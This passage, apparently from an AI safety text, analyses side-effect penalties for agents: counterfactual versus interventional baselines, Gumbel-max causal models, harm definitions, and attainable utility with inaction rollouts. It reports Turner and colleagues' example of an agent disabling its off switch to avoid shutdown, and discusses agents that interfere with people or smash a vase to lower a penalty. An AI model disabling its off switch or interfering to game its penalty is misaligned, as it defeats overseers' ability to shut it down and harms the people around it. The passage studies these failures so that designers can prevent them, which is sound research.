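Counterfactual harm and the counterfactual penalty can differ in either direction. If an agent moves furniture that nobody cares about, it changes the environment but harms no one. If Alice's assistant makes an extra $10 that she never asked for, the harm is 0, but a measure that also counts gains, like attainable utility, can count this as a side effect. For the two treatments, a penalty of 1 whenever a patient's outcome differs from the default would average 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.5 for treatment 2, because it adds benefit and harm. Conversely, harm can come from the task itself, as when a doctor prescribes treatment 2, which may be exactly what the task requires.

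The definition of harm also needs more information from the designer, who has to specify the person's utility for every outcome. Relative reachability needs only a list of states, and attainable utility needs only some auxiliary rewards, but both penalize changes that make no difference to anyone.

### When something else would have caused the damage anyway

In the table for the vase, the penalty for breaking it is zero when the person was about to break it anyway. This is a problem because an agent that can foresee the accident may smash the vase a moment earlier without penalty. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Richens and colleagues discuss a version in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so by the simple comparison Alice did him no harm.

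They respond by following only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome. To find the direct harm of the theft, they suppose that Alice doesn't steal the clubs but keep Eve's behaviour as it actually was. Eve did not rob Bob, so in this comparison he keeps his clubs and Alice has harmed him.

The method requires someone to choose the paths, and the causal model doesn't always determine which to choose. Richens and colleagues describe two cases with the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. They consider the theft harmful but not the shooting, so they use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm, over all paths, for the shooting.

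A path-specific penalty that holds other people's behaviour fixed can penalise pre-emptive breakage, but it has the serious drawback of missing the original example of interference. If the agent smashes the vase first, the person never knocks over an intact vase. Holding that fact fixed leaves the vase intact in the baseline, so the agent gets a penalty of 1, as intended. But if the agent blocks the person, the person doesn't knock over the vase then either. The vase is therefore intact both in the baseline and in what actually happens, and the agent gets no penalty for blocking the person.

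### A rival definition of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, handle pre-emption with a different definition. It uses a default utility d instead of a default action. An action harms a person if

- the actual outcome has a utility below d; and
- taking this action rather than some alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

In the technical sense used here, an action caused an outcome only if some alternative action would lead to a different outcome while some set of other variables, possibly empty, stays at its actual values. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the cannonball did not actually kill him, and if we hold that fact fixed, he survives without the heart attack. The heart attack therefore harmed him, provided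 that d is the utility of being alive.

For strict harm, Beckers and colleagues add the condition that the alternative would not have led to anything worse. In one example, a self-driving car hits a safety fence and slightly injures its passenger, Bob, to avoid a much worse collision. Compared with doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. If the car could have alerted Bob, and he would have steered clear, then it also strictly harmed him.

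The definition also gives different results for the two treatments. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) sets the default utility at being cured and compares each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, even those the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those.

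Richens and colleagues reply that treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment, and that missing out on a better drug is a failure to benefit. They also describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and a sharpshooter who then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The rival definition lets us hold fixed the fact that this other sharpshooter didn't fire, so by that definition the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

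Another objection is that checking every alternative and every set of variables quickly becomes infeasible in large models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the problem is intractable in general, but expect practical models to have few variables.

### Choosing the default

Beckers and colleagues object to the default action mainly because, if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They conclude that treating nobody would be preferable to treatment 2. That holds if the doctor cares only about minimizing harm. Under the harm-penalized objective, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 is better when λ is below 3.

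For interference, the default must score zero, because the baseline policy has to be optimal when there is no task. Using the rival definition as a penalty would violate this requirement. Half of untreated patients die, and at least one of the two treatments would have saved 92% of them, so by that definition doing nothing would harm 46% of all patients, more than either treatment would. An agent with no task would therefore have a reason to start treating people. This is an interference incentive by Krakovna and colleagues' definition, although it may be right for a doctor with a duty of care.

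The choice of default can also hide harm. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is 0, which Beckers and colleagues think is clearly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the default depends on the question being asked. An action is never harmful compared with itself, and someone who asks whether the drug hurt the patient is comparing it with giving no treatment.

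Medical ethics may call for a different standard. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that doctors may satisfy "first, do no harm" by giving a due standard of care, in which case harm in that sense is not simply counterfactual harm.

In some applications the default is obvious. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that narrows the options for a human expert. The default is the expert deciding alone, so the software can do harm only where the expert would have been right without it. The method searches for settings that keep the average harm below a limit chosen by the user. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline policy open. They note that even "doing nothing" is hard to express as a policy if the environment has no noop action.

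A default that changes from one comparison to the next causes a further problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, compare three options for latent tuberculosis by counting how many patients would do better or worse:

- strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half of patients;
- weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half;
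- no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds.

A doctor who keeps switching to an option that helps at least as many patients as it harms can thus end up with one that harms most patients compared with the original option. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which can't produce a cycle. Their example relies on ignoring the size of each gain and loss. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures the frequency and size of harm separately, as a harm rate (the share of people harmed) and a harm value (the average loss). A fixed default also prevents the cycle, because the harm-penalized objective then gives each option a single score.

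### Which chance events to hold fixed

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, question whether every chance event should be held fixed. A player must fire either a gun with a 1/6 chance of killing them or one with a 1/7 chance. The outcomes are independent, and the 1/6 gun is the default. With probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, switching to the safer gun saves a player who would have died, and with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, it kills one who would have lived. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, keeping the more dangerous gun scores better. The harm-penalized objective gives the same result whenever λ is above 0.2.

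Their remedy is to average over the spin of the cylinder before comparing the guns. Switching then raises the probability of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, a clear improvement. They would not average in every case. Suppose one snakebite antidote fails in the 1/6 of people with a certain gene, and another fails in the 1/7 with an unrelated gene. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but switching antidotes kills particular people whom the old one would have saved, and Gelman and Mikhaeil think it can make sense to give those deaths extra weight. When a case involves both chance and differences between people, they would hold the differences fixed and average over the rest.

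*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that the recommendation isn't always absurd. It applies the same numbers to a judge who can either release people after arrest or require cash bail. About 86% avoid rearrest under cash bail and 83% under release, yet preferring release no longer seems absurd. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) generalizes Pearl's framework so that counterfactuals can themselves be random, without assuming that hidden noise determines every outcome.

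The vase example raises the same question as the guns. Moving the vase to the other table leaves its chance of breaking at 10%, yet the counterfactual penalty is 0.20. A designer who sees the person's path through the room as similar to the spin of a cylinder could average over the path, and the penalty for moving the vase would fall to 0. But the penalty for blocking the person and breaking the vase at random would also fall to 0, because averaging over the path brings back the interventional baseline.

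## Why data cannot settle the counterfactual baseline

Even after deciding which chance events to hold fixed, a designer needs a structural causal model to calculate a counterfactual penalty, because the model specifies what those events would have led to under the baseline policy. Data about the environment can determine the transition probabilities, but many causal models produce the same probabilities, and these models can give different penalties for the same behaviour.

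### Two models of the same room

Take the room with two tables again, reduced to a single step. The agent either leaves the vase on the left table, which is the baseline, or moves it to the right one. In both cases the vase breaks with a probability of 0.1. Let the noise u be uniform between 0 and 1. Two causal models fit this description:

- In model A, the vase breaks when u is below 0.1, whichever table it is on. Clumsy visitors knock into everything.
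- In model B, a vase on the left table breaks when u is below 0.1, and a vase on the right table breaks when u is between 0.1 and 0.2. A clumsy visitor knocks into only one table.

In model A, moving the vase never changes what happens to it, so the counterfactual penalty is 0. In model B the penalty is 0.20, as calculated earlier. Blocking the person has a penalty of 0.10 in both models. If the task forces the agent to do one or the other, it will move the vase in model A and block the person in model B.

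No experiment with the vase can show whether model A or model B is right. The probability of any record of states and actions is the product of the probabilities that the experimenter picks each action and the probabilities that each action leads to the next recorded state. The first do not depend on the causal model, and the second are the same in A and B. A million visits with the vase on each table would show a breakage rate of about 10% for both tables, but the vase is never on both tables in the same visit, so no visit shows whether a vase that broke on one table would also have broken on the other.

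A camera could help by showing how often people bump into the empty table, but the designer would have to assume that they would have taken the same path if the vase had been there. This is often reasonable, but it comes from knowledge of how people walk through rooms, which the breakage records don't contain. A simulator doesn't remove the difficulty either, because one programmer could write model A and another model B, and both would match the same data.

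An experiment can measure the average reward that the baseline policy would have earned, but not the average counterfactual penalty. That penalty depends on how the outcomes of the baseline policy are paired with those of the agent's policy.

### What the data do establish

The data still limit the possible answers. Suppose 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with treatment. Let h be the share harmed by treatment, meaning those who would recover only without it. These two totals and h determine every other entry in the table.

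| | Recovers untreated | Does not recover untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers treated | 0.5 − h | 0.3 + h | 0.8 |
| Does not recover treated | h | 0.2 − h | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

No entry can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 0.2. In general, if p is the recovery rate with treatment and q the rate without it,

max(0, q − p) ≤ h ≤ min(q, 1 − p)

The two treatments in the earlier example have harms of 0 and 0.1, which are both inside this interval. At the upper end, everyone who fails to recover with treatment would have recovered without it.

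The treatment changes the outcome for a share h + (0.3 + h) of patients, which is between 0.3 and 0.7. This share is the counterfactual penalty if any change counts as 1. The lower end of the range is the interventional penalty, as the coupling inequality requires. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive the same interval and treat this share as a "slack variable" that trial data leave undetermined. They show that the interval shrinks to a point only if the outcome of at least one of the two actions is certain. The outcomes of blocking the person and breaking the vase are both certain, so each has the same penalty in every causal model, while the penalty for moving the vase can be anything from 0 to 0.20.

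Records of what people chose to do can narrow the interval when combined with an experiment. In the earlier example, the operator makes the agent block the person on 8 visits in 100, and the vase breaks on 2 of the other 92. In an experiment where the agent always does nothing, the vase breaks on 10 visits in 100. The 8 extra breakages can only come from the visits on which the operator would have intervened, so every intervention saved a vase. This reasoning assumes that the visitors and the operator's judgement are the same in both sets of data. Dawid and Senn consider the equivalent assumption about patients highly implausible, citing a large arthritis trial whose two halves followed nearly identical protocols but had very different patients.

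### The Gumbel-max model

Most work on counterfactuals in decision processes assumes one particular causal model. The usual choice is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for this purpose. Each possible next state s gets a score, and the state with the highest score is the one that occurs:

sₜ₊₁ = the s that maximizes log P(s | sₜ, aₜ) + Gₛ

The noise terms Gₛ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, each computed as −log(−log u) with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each state s then has the highest score with probability exactly P(s | sₜ, aₜ), so the model can reproduce any process with a finite number of states. In the counterfactual run, the noise terms keep their values and only the log probabilities change.

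To infer the noise from an observed transition to state i, one can draw many complete sets of noise terms and keep only those in which i wins. A faster method uses the fact that the winning score always has the same distribution, whichever state wins:

1. Draw the winning score and give it to state i.
2. Draw each other state's score from its own distribution, cut off at the winning score.
3. Subtract the log probabilities of the actual action, which leaves the noise terms.
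4. Add the log probabilities of the baseline action and see which state now wins.

Repeating this many times gives the distribution of the counterfactual state.

Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it satisfies a condition they call **counterfactual stability**. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i under the actual action and p′ᵢ its probability under the alternative. If i occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be some other j only if

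p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

The outcome changes from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. This follows from two inequalities. Since i won in the actual run, log pᵢ + Gᵢ > log pⱼ + Gⱼ. If j wins in the counterfactual run, log p′ⱼ + Gⱼ > log p′ᵢ + Gᵢ. Adding the two cancels the noise and leaves the condition p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ.

Their motivating example has four outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and an alternative action that changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Outcome 2 occurs. Suppose each action divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments as long as the outcomes' probabilities, and the same uniform random number selects the outcome under both actions. If the segments are in numerical order, the counterfactual outcome is 3. Stability rules out this answer because the alternative action makes 3 less likely and leaves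 the probability of 2 unchanged. If outcomes 3 and 4 swap places in the order, the counterfactual outcome is 4.

But stability also rules out model B, which describes an ordinary room. Moving the vase leaves both probabilities unchanged, so stability requires the same outcome on either table. With only two outcomes, stability always gives the smallest penalty consistent with the data. In the treatment example it gives a harm of 0, so a drug that kills one patient in ten who would otherwise have lived would count as harmless.

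A Gumbel-max model can also hide offsetting. Suppose the agent shuts the vase in a machine that breaks it 10% of the time, regardless of what the person does. The true counterfactual penalty is 0.18 because the machine and the person are independent. But if the model records only whether the vase is broken, the Gumbel-max penalty is 0.

The model is safer as a guide for human reviewers than as the basis for a penalty, which goes straight into the agent's reward without anyone checking it. Oberst and Sontag took 1,000 simulated sepsis patients and learned a treatment policy from records that left out blood glucose and diabetes. The policy was worse than the doctors', but the counterfactual estimate and the ordinary ones all rated it better. For about 10% of the patients, the model predicted that someone who had died would probably have lived under the new policy. A review of one of these cases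 showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

### Answers that come from the noise model

Even when stability is acceptable, the Gumbel-max model adds further assumptions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives an example with three states and one action. From state 0, the process moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Someone observes a move from state 0 to state 1 and asks where the process would have gone if it had been in state 1 instead of state 0.

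States 0 and 2 were equally likely and neither occurred, so the observation gives no reason to favour one over the other. Lally and colleagues argue that the probabilities should therefore stay at 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max model changes them to 0.35 and 0.65. In that model, the fact that neither state occurred implies that neither had a very high noise term. This reduces the probability of state 0 because it starts from the lower probability and needs a larger lead in noise to occur. If state 2 were the one with a broken vase, the model would raise the estimated risk of default damage from 60% to 65% only because of the shape of the noise distribution. No data could refute the 65%, however, because every value from 0 to 1 is given by some causal model that fits the data.

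The result also depends on how the designer describes the states. When the description records only whether the vase is broken, the Gumbel-max penalty for moving the vase is 0. Adding the vase's position makes "intact on the left" and "intact on the right" different states with independent noise terms, which raises the penalty to 0.18.

This causes a problem when the agent has walked to another part of the room to do its task. Its position makes every later state different from the baseline state, so the vase's noise in the actual run is now independent of its noise in the baseline run. The counterfactual baseline has become a fresh-sample baseline, and the agent again has a reason to block the person. An agent that never leaves the baseline still has a penalty of 0, so the problem does not count as interference under the formal definition. The designer can avoid it by giving the vase its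 own noise term that doesn't depend on the agent's position, but this means supplying part of the causal model by hand.

Kazemi and colleagues study the same fading of the observed run's influence. They search in hindsight for better courses of action, but allow only those that stay within k steps of a state the observed run still influences. In a 4 × 4 grid where the observed path ended on a dangerous square, they found no improvement for k up to 6, but k = 7 was enough to reach the goal. In a model of an epidemic with one infected person, the best plan was to vaccinate that person at once. Their method found this plan only without the restriction, and the result was then no longer specific to the observed outbreak. The restriction can't keep a baseline tied to the agent's run, because the designer fixes the baseline policy in advance and can't steer it back towards that run.

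It is also an assumption that the influence disappears at all. Suppose the observed transition had a probability of 0.5, and the counterfactual action leads to one of two entirely different states, each with probability 0.5. Under the Gumbel-max model, the observation leaves these probabilities at 0.5. Across all compatible models, the probability of either state given the observation can be anything from 0 to 1.

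### Bounds over every compatible model

Instead of choosing a model, Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any compatible model allows. Let o be the probability of the observed transition and c the ordinary probability of the counterfactual one. Without further assumptions, the bounds are

max(0, (c − (1 − o)) / o) ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(1, c / o)

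The reasoning is the same as for the patients. A share o of the noise values leads to the observed transition and a share c to the counterfactual one, and the two shares can overlap as much or as little as their sizes allow. Suppose the vase has a 0.1 chance of breaking whether or not the agent moves it, so c = 0.1. If the agent moved the vase and it survived (o = 0.9), the probability that it would have broken on the left table is between 0 and 0.11. If it broke (o = 0.1), that probability is between 0 and 1. The data therefore constrain the probability least after a rare event, which is when people are most likely to ask who was to blame.

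Bounds this wide can become useless over many steps. Lally and colleagues narrow them with counterfactual stability and a second condition, counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that an outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the counterfactual run than it ordinarily would be, and a possible outcome that didn't occur can't be more likely. In the three-state example, the two conditions give exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

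For 100 observed paths in each environment, they then computed the policy with the best worst-case result in hindsight and compared it with the policy chosen using the Gumbel-max model. In the two grid worlds, a higher p means more predictable movement.

| Environment | Average width of bounds, no assumptions | Average width, both assumptions | Worst-case value, robust policy | Worst-case value, Gumbel-max policy |
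|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, p = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, p = 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy necessarily scores best in this comparison because it maximizes the quantity in the last two columns. The size of the gap is more informative, especially for sepsis. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better on average across compatible models, for example after a catastrophic sepsis path. The two assumptions narrow the bounds only slightly, so a designer who needs to allow for rooms like model B can drop them without widening the bounds much. Computing the bounds is also 4 to 251 times as fast as the Gumbel-max method.

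All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) extends the bounds to probabilities estimated from data. It puts a confidence interval around each transition probability and takes the extremes over all the processes and causal models that remain possible. In the more predictable grid world, it estimates a good policy's value, which was actually 333, from paths generated by a worse policy.

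| Simulated paths used for learning | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data removes statistical uncertainty, and the bounds approach those for exact probabilities. The remaining width of 138 is causal uncertainty, which no number of paths would reduce.

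In the same study, Lally and colleagues searched for the fewest changes of action that would have guaranteed a better expected result. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, one change was enough to avoid the fire in most counterfactual paths, and two changes let more than 60% of them reach the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed.

### Dawid's objection and Pearl's reply

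The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that questions without an empirical answer should play no part in decisions. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argued that nobody can observe a counterfactual or test the assumptions behind it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He called counterfactual arguments "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for predicting the effects of an action. He also proposed the principle, which he named Jeffreys's Law, that models we can't tell apart by observation should lead to the same inferences.

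The counterfactual penalty violates this principle, since it is 0 under model A and 0.20 under model B. The interventional penalty satisfies it. The fresh-sample penalty does too, which shows that satisfying the principle isn't enough to make a baseline good.

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactuals are predictions in another form. We can use Ohm's law to calculate what the voltage across a resistor would have been with a different current, and nobody considers this untestable. Pearl applied the point to Dawid's own example of a headache that goes away after an aspirin. In Pearl's view, the answer to whether the aspirin cured the headache is a prediction of how likely aspirin is to help with that person's next one, so researchers can test it by following the same people over many headaches. He read Jeffreys's Law as requiring that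 the available kind of experiment be able to settle the question, and argued that repeated trials settle questions that a single trial can't.

Pearl's test assumes, as he says, that the relevant noise persists from one trial to the next. If the same clumsy visitor comes every day, a researcher can move the vase between tables and learn which ones that visitor knocks into. But anything that persists belongs in the description of the state, and in a Markov decision process the noise at each step is new. The snakebite and the revolver differ in the same way, since a gene is still there at the next bite, while the result of spinning the cylinder doesn't carry over. Irreversible effects are another problem, because a patient whose headache returns can try the other drug, but a patient who has died can't.

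Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, treats causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which outside data help someone choose an action. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, describes that framework as compatible in many ways with causal graphs. Their disagreement is about whether decisions need anything beyond interventions.

Dawid and Senn test this on an example from Scott Mueller and Pearl. In a trial, 49% of men recover with a drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, men choose for themselves, and 70% take the drug. Of all men, 49% take it and recover, and 21% decline it and recover. The first figure already equals the trial's recovery rate with the drug, so men who would decline the drug never recover with it. By the same reasoning, men who would choose it never recover without it. The drug therefore benefits 49% of men and harms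 21%. A doctor who wants three times as much benefit as harm would withhold it, and only 21% would recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to call this ethical. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* likewise concludes that when the outcome is death, the counterfactual approach will generally lead to more deaths.

This objection assumes that only the number of recoveries matters, which Richens and colleagues deny when they give harm extra weight. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) gives a different reply that does not depend on values. It argues that Mueller and Pearl let only the counterfactual analysis use the data from outside the trial. An interventional analysis that uses the same data also detects the harm, and the paper proves that the two analyses always agree on whether harm is present, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions.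 In the example, a doctor can ask each man what he would choose and follow his answer, which gives a recovery rate of 49% + 21% = 70%, better than treating everyone or no one.

### Choosing a penalty from an interval

A designer who accepts that the data give only an interval for harm still has to subtract a single number from the reward, and the choice of number can decide whether an action is worth taking. The harm-penalized objective weights harm by λ. Treatment raises recovery from 0.5 to 0.8, and its harm is between 0 and 0.2. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses the worst case. It divides the average effect by the upper bound on harm to get the largest λ that still justifies treatment, here 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Using the midpoint of the interval would raise this limit to 3, and using the lower end would remove it.

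The definition of interference doesn't favour any of these choices, because doing nothing has the lowest possible penalty, 0, in every causal model.

The worst case looks cautious, but it has a bias when the task forces the agent to depart from the baseline. If the vase breaks with probability p by default and q under the agent's policy, the largest possible counterfactual penalty is

min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

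The worst-case penalty is lowest at q = 0 when p is below 1/2 and at q = 1 when p is above 1/2. If a visitor breaks the vase 60% of the time, moving the vase to an equally risky table has a worst-case penalty of 0.80, while smashing the vase has a penalty of 0.40. The agent can lower its penalty by making the outcome certain, as it can with a fresh-sample baseline.

The midpoint of the interval, which Dawid and Senn attribute to Ang Li and Pearl, is 0.10 for moving the vase in the original room, the same as for blocking the person. But nothing in the data makes the midpoint more likely than any other point in the interval. Dawid and Senn also object that weighing benefit against harm this way can lead to fewer recoveries.

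The lower end is the interventional value, which depends only on what experiments can establish and doesn't reward the agent for removing chance from the room. Its weakness is offsetting, which the designer can partly repair by calculating the value separately for each action the agent takes. Suppose the agent blocks the person and then tosses its own coin to decide whether to break the vase. The value is 0.10 if it leaves the vase alone and 0.90 if it breaks it. With a 10% chance of breaking it, the average is 0.18 in every causal model, because the coin is independent of the person. The machine that breaks the vase 10% of the time still escapes the penalty. For an action like that, the designer could use the lower end as the penalty and have a person review the case whenever the interval is wide.

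## Baselines that restart at every step

A counterfactual penalty needs a causal model because the actual run and the baseline run separate at the start, and every later chance event must be matched between them. The stepwise baseline avoids most of this matching by starting from the state the agent has actually reached and replacing only the last action with a noop. Both sides of the comparison therefore share the outcomes of earlier chance events. For example, if the person knocked the vase over yesterday, it is broken today on both sides.

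Chance still affects the next step and any simulated future after it, so *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* defines the stepwise baseline as a probability distribution over next states. If the designer draws one state from this distribution, independently of what actually happens next, that state is a fresh-sample baseline for the step. If the person's visit takes one step, the average penalty is again 0.18 for doing nothing and 0.10 for blocking the person. But the agent now incurs the penalty only once, because from the next step onwards a broken vase is broken in the baseline too. The agent still has an incentive to block the person, but it is a hundred times weaker. Blocking reduces the penalty by 0.08β per visit, compared with 8β when the baseline runs from the start and γ is 0.99.

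### Comparing average values

The attainable utility penalty of Turner and colleagues removes the remaining incentive. For an auxiliary reward function r, let Qᵣ(s, a) be the average discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for r. The penalty for a is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵣ |Qᵣ(s, a) − Qᵣ(s, noop)|

Turner and colleagues divide this by the sum of the values Qᵣ(s, noop), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. They then multiply by a weight λ and subtract the result from the task reward.

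Each Q-value is already an average over chance, so it can be calculated from the transition probabilities without pairing outcomes. Naiff and Goel note that the baseline Q-values are fixed numbers, whereas the state that results from doing nothing since the start is random. If a is the noop, the formula subtracts each Q-value from itself, so the penalty is 0. The penalty can't be negative, so an agent that always does nothing has the lowest possible total penalty, however random the environment. This proves that there is no interference incentive if the baseline policy is to do nothing, and the proof needs neither a random seed nor a causal model.

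Suppose the only auxiliary reward pays 1 after the visit if the vase is intact. Ignoring discounting, the noop has a Q-value of 0.9. The penalty is then 0.10 for blocking the person, 0.90 for breaking the vase and 0 for moving it to the other table, which are the interventional penalties calculated earlier. In general, the attainable utility penalty for a step is never higher than the interventional one. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on the state, the two Q-values differ by γ times the difference in the average value V of the next state. For next states x (after the action) and y (after the noop),

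|E[V(x)] − E[V(y)]| ≤ E|V(x) − V(y)|

under every coupling of x and y, including the cheapest one, which defines the interventional penalty.

Averaging also solves the problem in the example of the voter's breakfast. If Alice has a 50% chance of winning whatever the voter eats, an auxiliary reward for her victory has the same Q-value after any breakfast. Exact Q-values average over the chaos, so the problem with chaotic environments that Lindner and colleagues describe arises for the stepwise baseline only when the penalty compares two particular states.

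An agent has to learn the Q-values. Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning, which adjusts its estimates after every step, converges to the correct penalty with probability 1 in a finite environment. The proof requires a learning rate that shrinks over time. Their gridworld experiments used a learning rate of 1, so each new outcome completely replaced the old estimate. This causes no problem in a deterministic gridworld. But in the room with the vase, the estimate for the noop would be a fresh sample, reflecting only what happened the last time the agent did nothing. Doing nothing would still have a penalty of 0, but a harmless action such as walking across the room would have an average penalty of 0.18, more than the penalty for blocking the person.

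### What an average leaves out

The penalty for moving the vase is 0, even though the move saves the vase on some visits and breaks it on others. The penalty is also 0 for shutting the vase in a machine that breaks it 10% of the time.

Different distributions can also have the same average. Suppose a cat is about to break exactly one of two vases, and the agent can act so that instead both break with probability 1/2 and neither breaks otherwise. An auxiliary reward that counts intact vases averages 1 whether or not the agent acts, so the penalty is 0, although acting and doing nothing have no possible outcome in common. The interventional penalty, with the difference in the count as its deviation measure, is 1. A second auxiliary reward, for having both vases intact, would detect the difference, since its average is 0 if the agent does nothing and 1/2 if it acts. Adding auxiliary rewards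 brings the penalty closer to a comparison of whole distributions, but no set of rewards that depend only on the state can distinguish two actions that lead to the same distribution.

Restarting the baseline does solve one problem with an interventional penalty that compares only final outcomes. Under that penalty, an agent that blocked the person could bring its penalty back to 0 by breaking the vase 10% of the time. Under the stepwise baseline, blocking adds a penalty of 0.10. Once the person has gone, the vase would stay intact if the agent did nothing, so breaking it adds another 1. An agent that breaks it with probability q has an average penalty of 0.10 + q, which is lowest at q = 0. The machine still escapes the penalty because it swaps one risk for the other in a single action.

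### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Q-values include future reward, but they are calculated as if the agent will act optimally after the current action, and this can hide a delayed effect. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at the first step hardly changes the Q-value, because an agent that waits can still disable it at the second. Turner and colleagues put the penalty at 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their γ of 0.996.

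Their remedy is an **inaction rollout**, which simulates what follows if the agent takes only noops from some point on. One rollout starts after the agent's action and another after a noop, and the penalty compares the resulting states. The agent with rollouts up to the ninth step behaved as intended in all five gridworld tests. An agent without rollouts failed only the off-switch test.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time, so they miss anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues include all later times. If sₖ is the state after k noops from s, the rollout value of s is

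RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

where V is the reachability of some state or the value of some auxiliary reward. In a deterministic environment this has a recursive form:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

The published formula also multiplies the last term by 1 − γ, which doesn't follow from the definition. The formula assumes determinism by using I(s), the single state that a noop in s leads to. In a random environment a noop can lead to many states, so I(s) doesn't exist.

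For attainable utility and relative reachability, the natural repair is to replace RV(I(s)) with the average of RV over the states a noop can lead to. If the calculation also averages over the agent's next state before taking the difference, there is no need to pair chance events. Unreachability is harder to repair because its recursive formula contains R(I(s₁); I(s₂)), which is how easily the agent could get from one rollout's state to the other's. The average of this term depends on which states occur together, so the designer has to choose a coupling, and data can't determine the right one.

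In a large environment, the designer can't calculate these averages exactly and has to estimate them from simulated rollouts. This brings back some of the fresh-sample problem. With one independent rollout on each side, the average penalty is 0.18 for walking across the room and 0.10 for blocking the person. With 100 rollouts on each side, the penalty for walking falls to about 0.034 and the penalty for blocking stays at 0.10. The order is now right, but the harmless action is still penalized, because the absolute value turns estimation errors in either direction into a positive penalty.

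Using the same random numbers on both sides of the comparison reduces the error, and eliminates it for walking. Any causal model that fits the transition probabilities works, because the average difference doesn't depend on how the outcomes are paired. The program must average the differences before taking the absolute value. Taking the absolute value of each pair's difference first gives a counterfactual penalty, which does depend on the model.

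The designer must also choose what the agent does during a rollout. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent considering a jump can't plan its landing if the rollout contains only noops, so they suggest using the agent's current policy for that rollout. Noops can also be a bad default. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a winding road, and the car would crash at any moment if the agent did nothing. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In a comment on a 2020 post by Vika, Turner proposed training a simple policy that captures normal behaviour and using it in place of the noop.

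### The open door

Even a perfect rollout can leave the agent with no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind is certain to knock over a vase inside. Suppose instead that the wind knocks over the vase with probability q, and that the deviation is 1 if the vase is broken on one side of the comparison and intact on the other.

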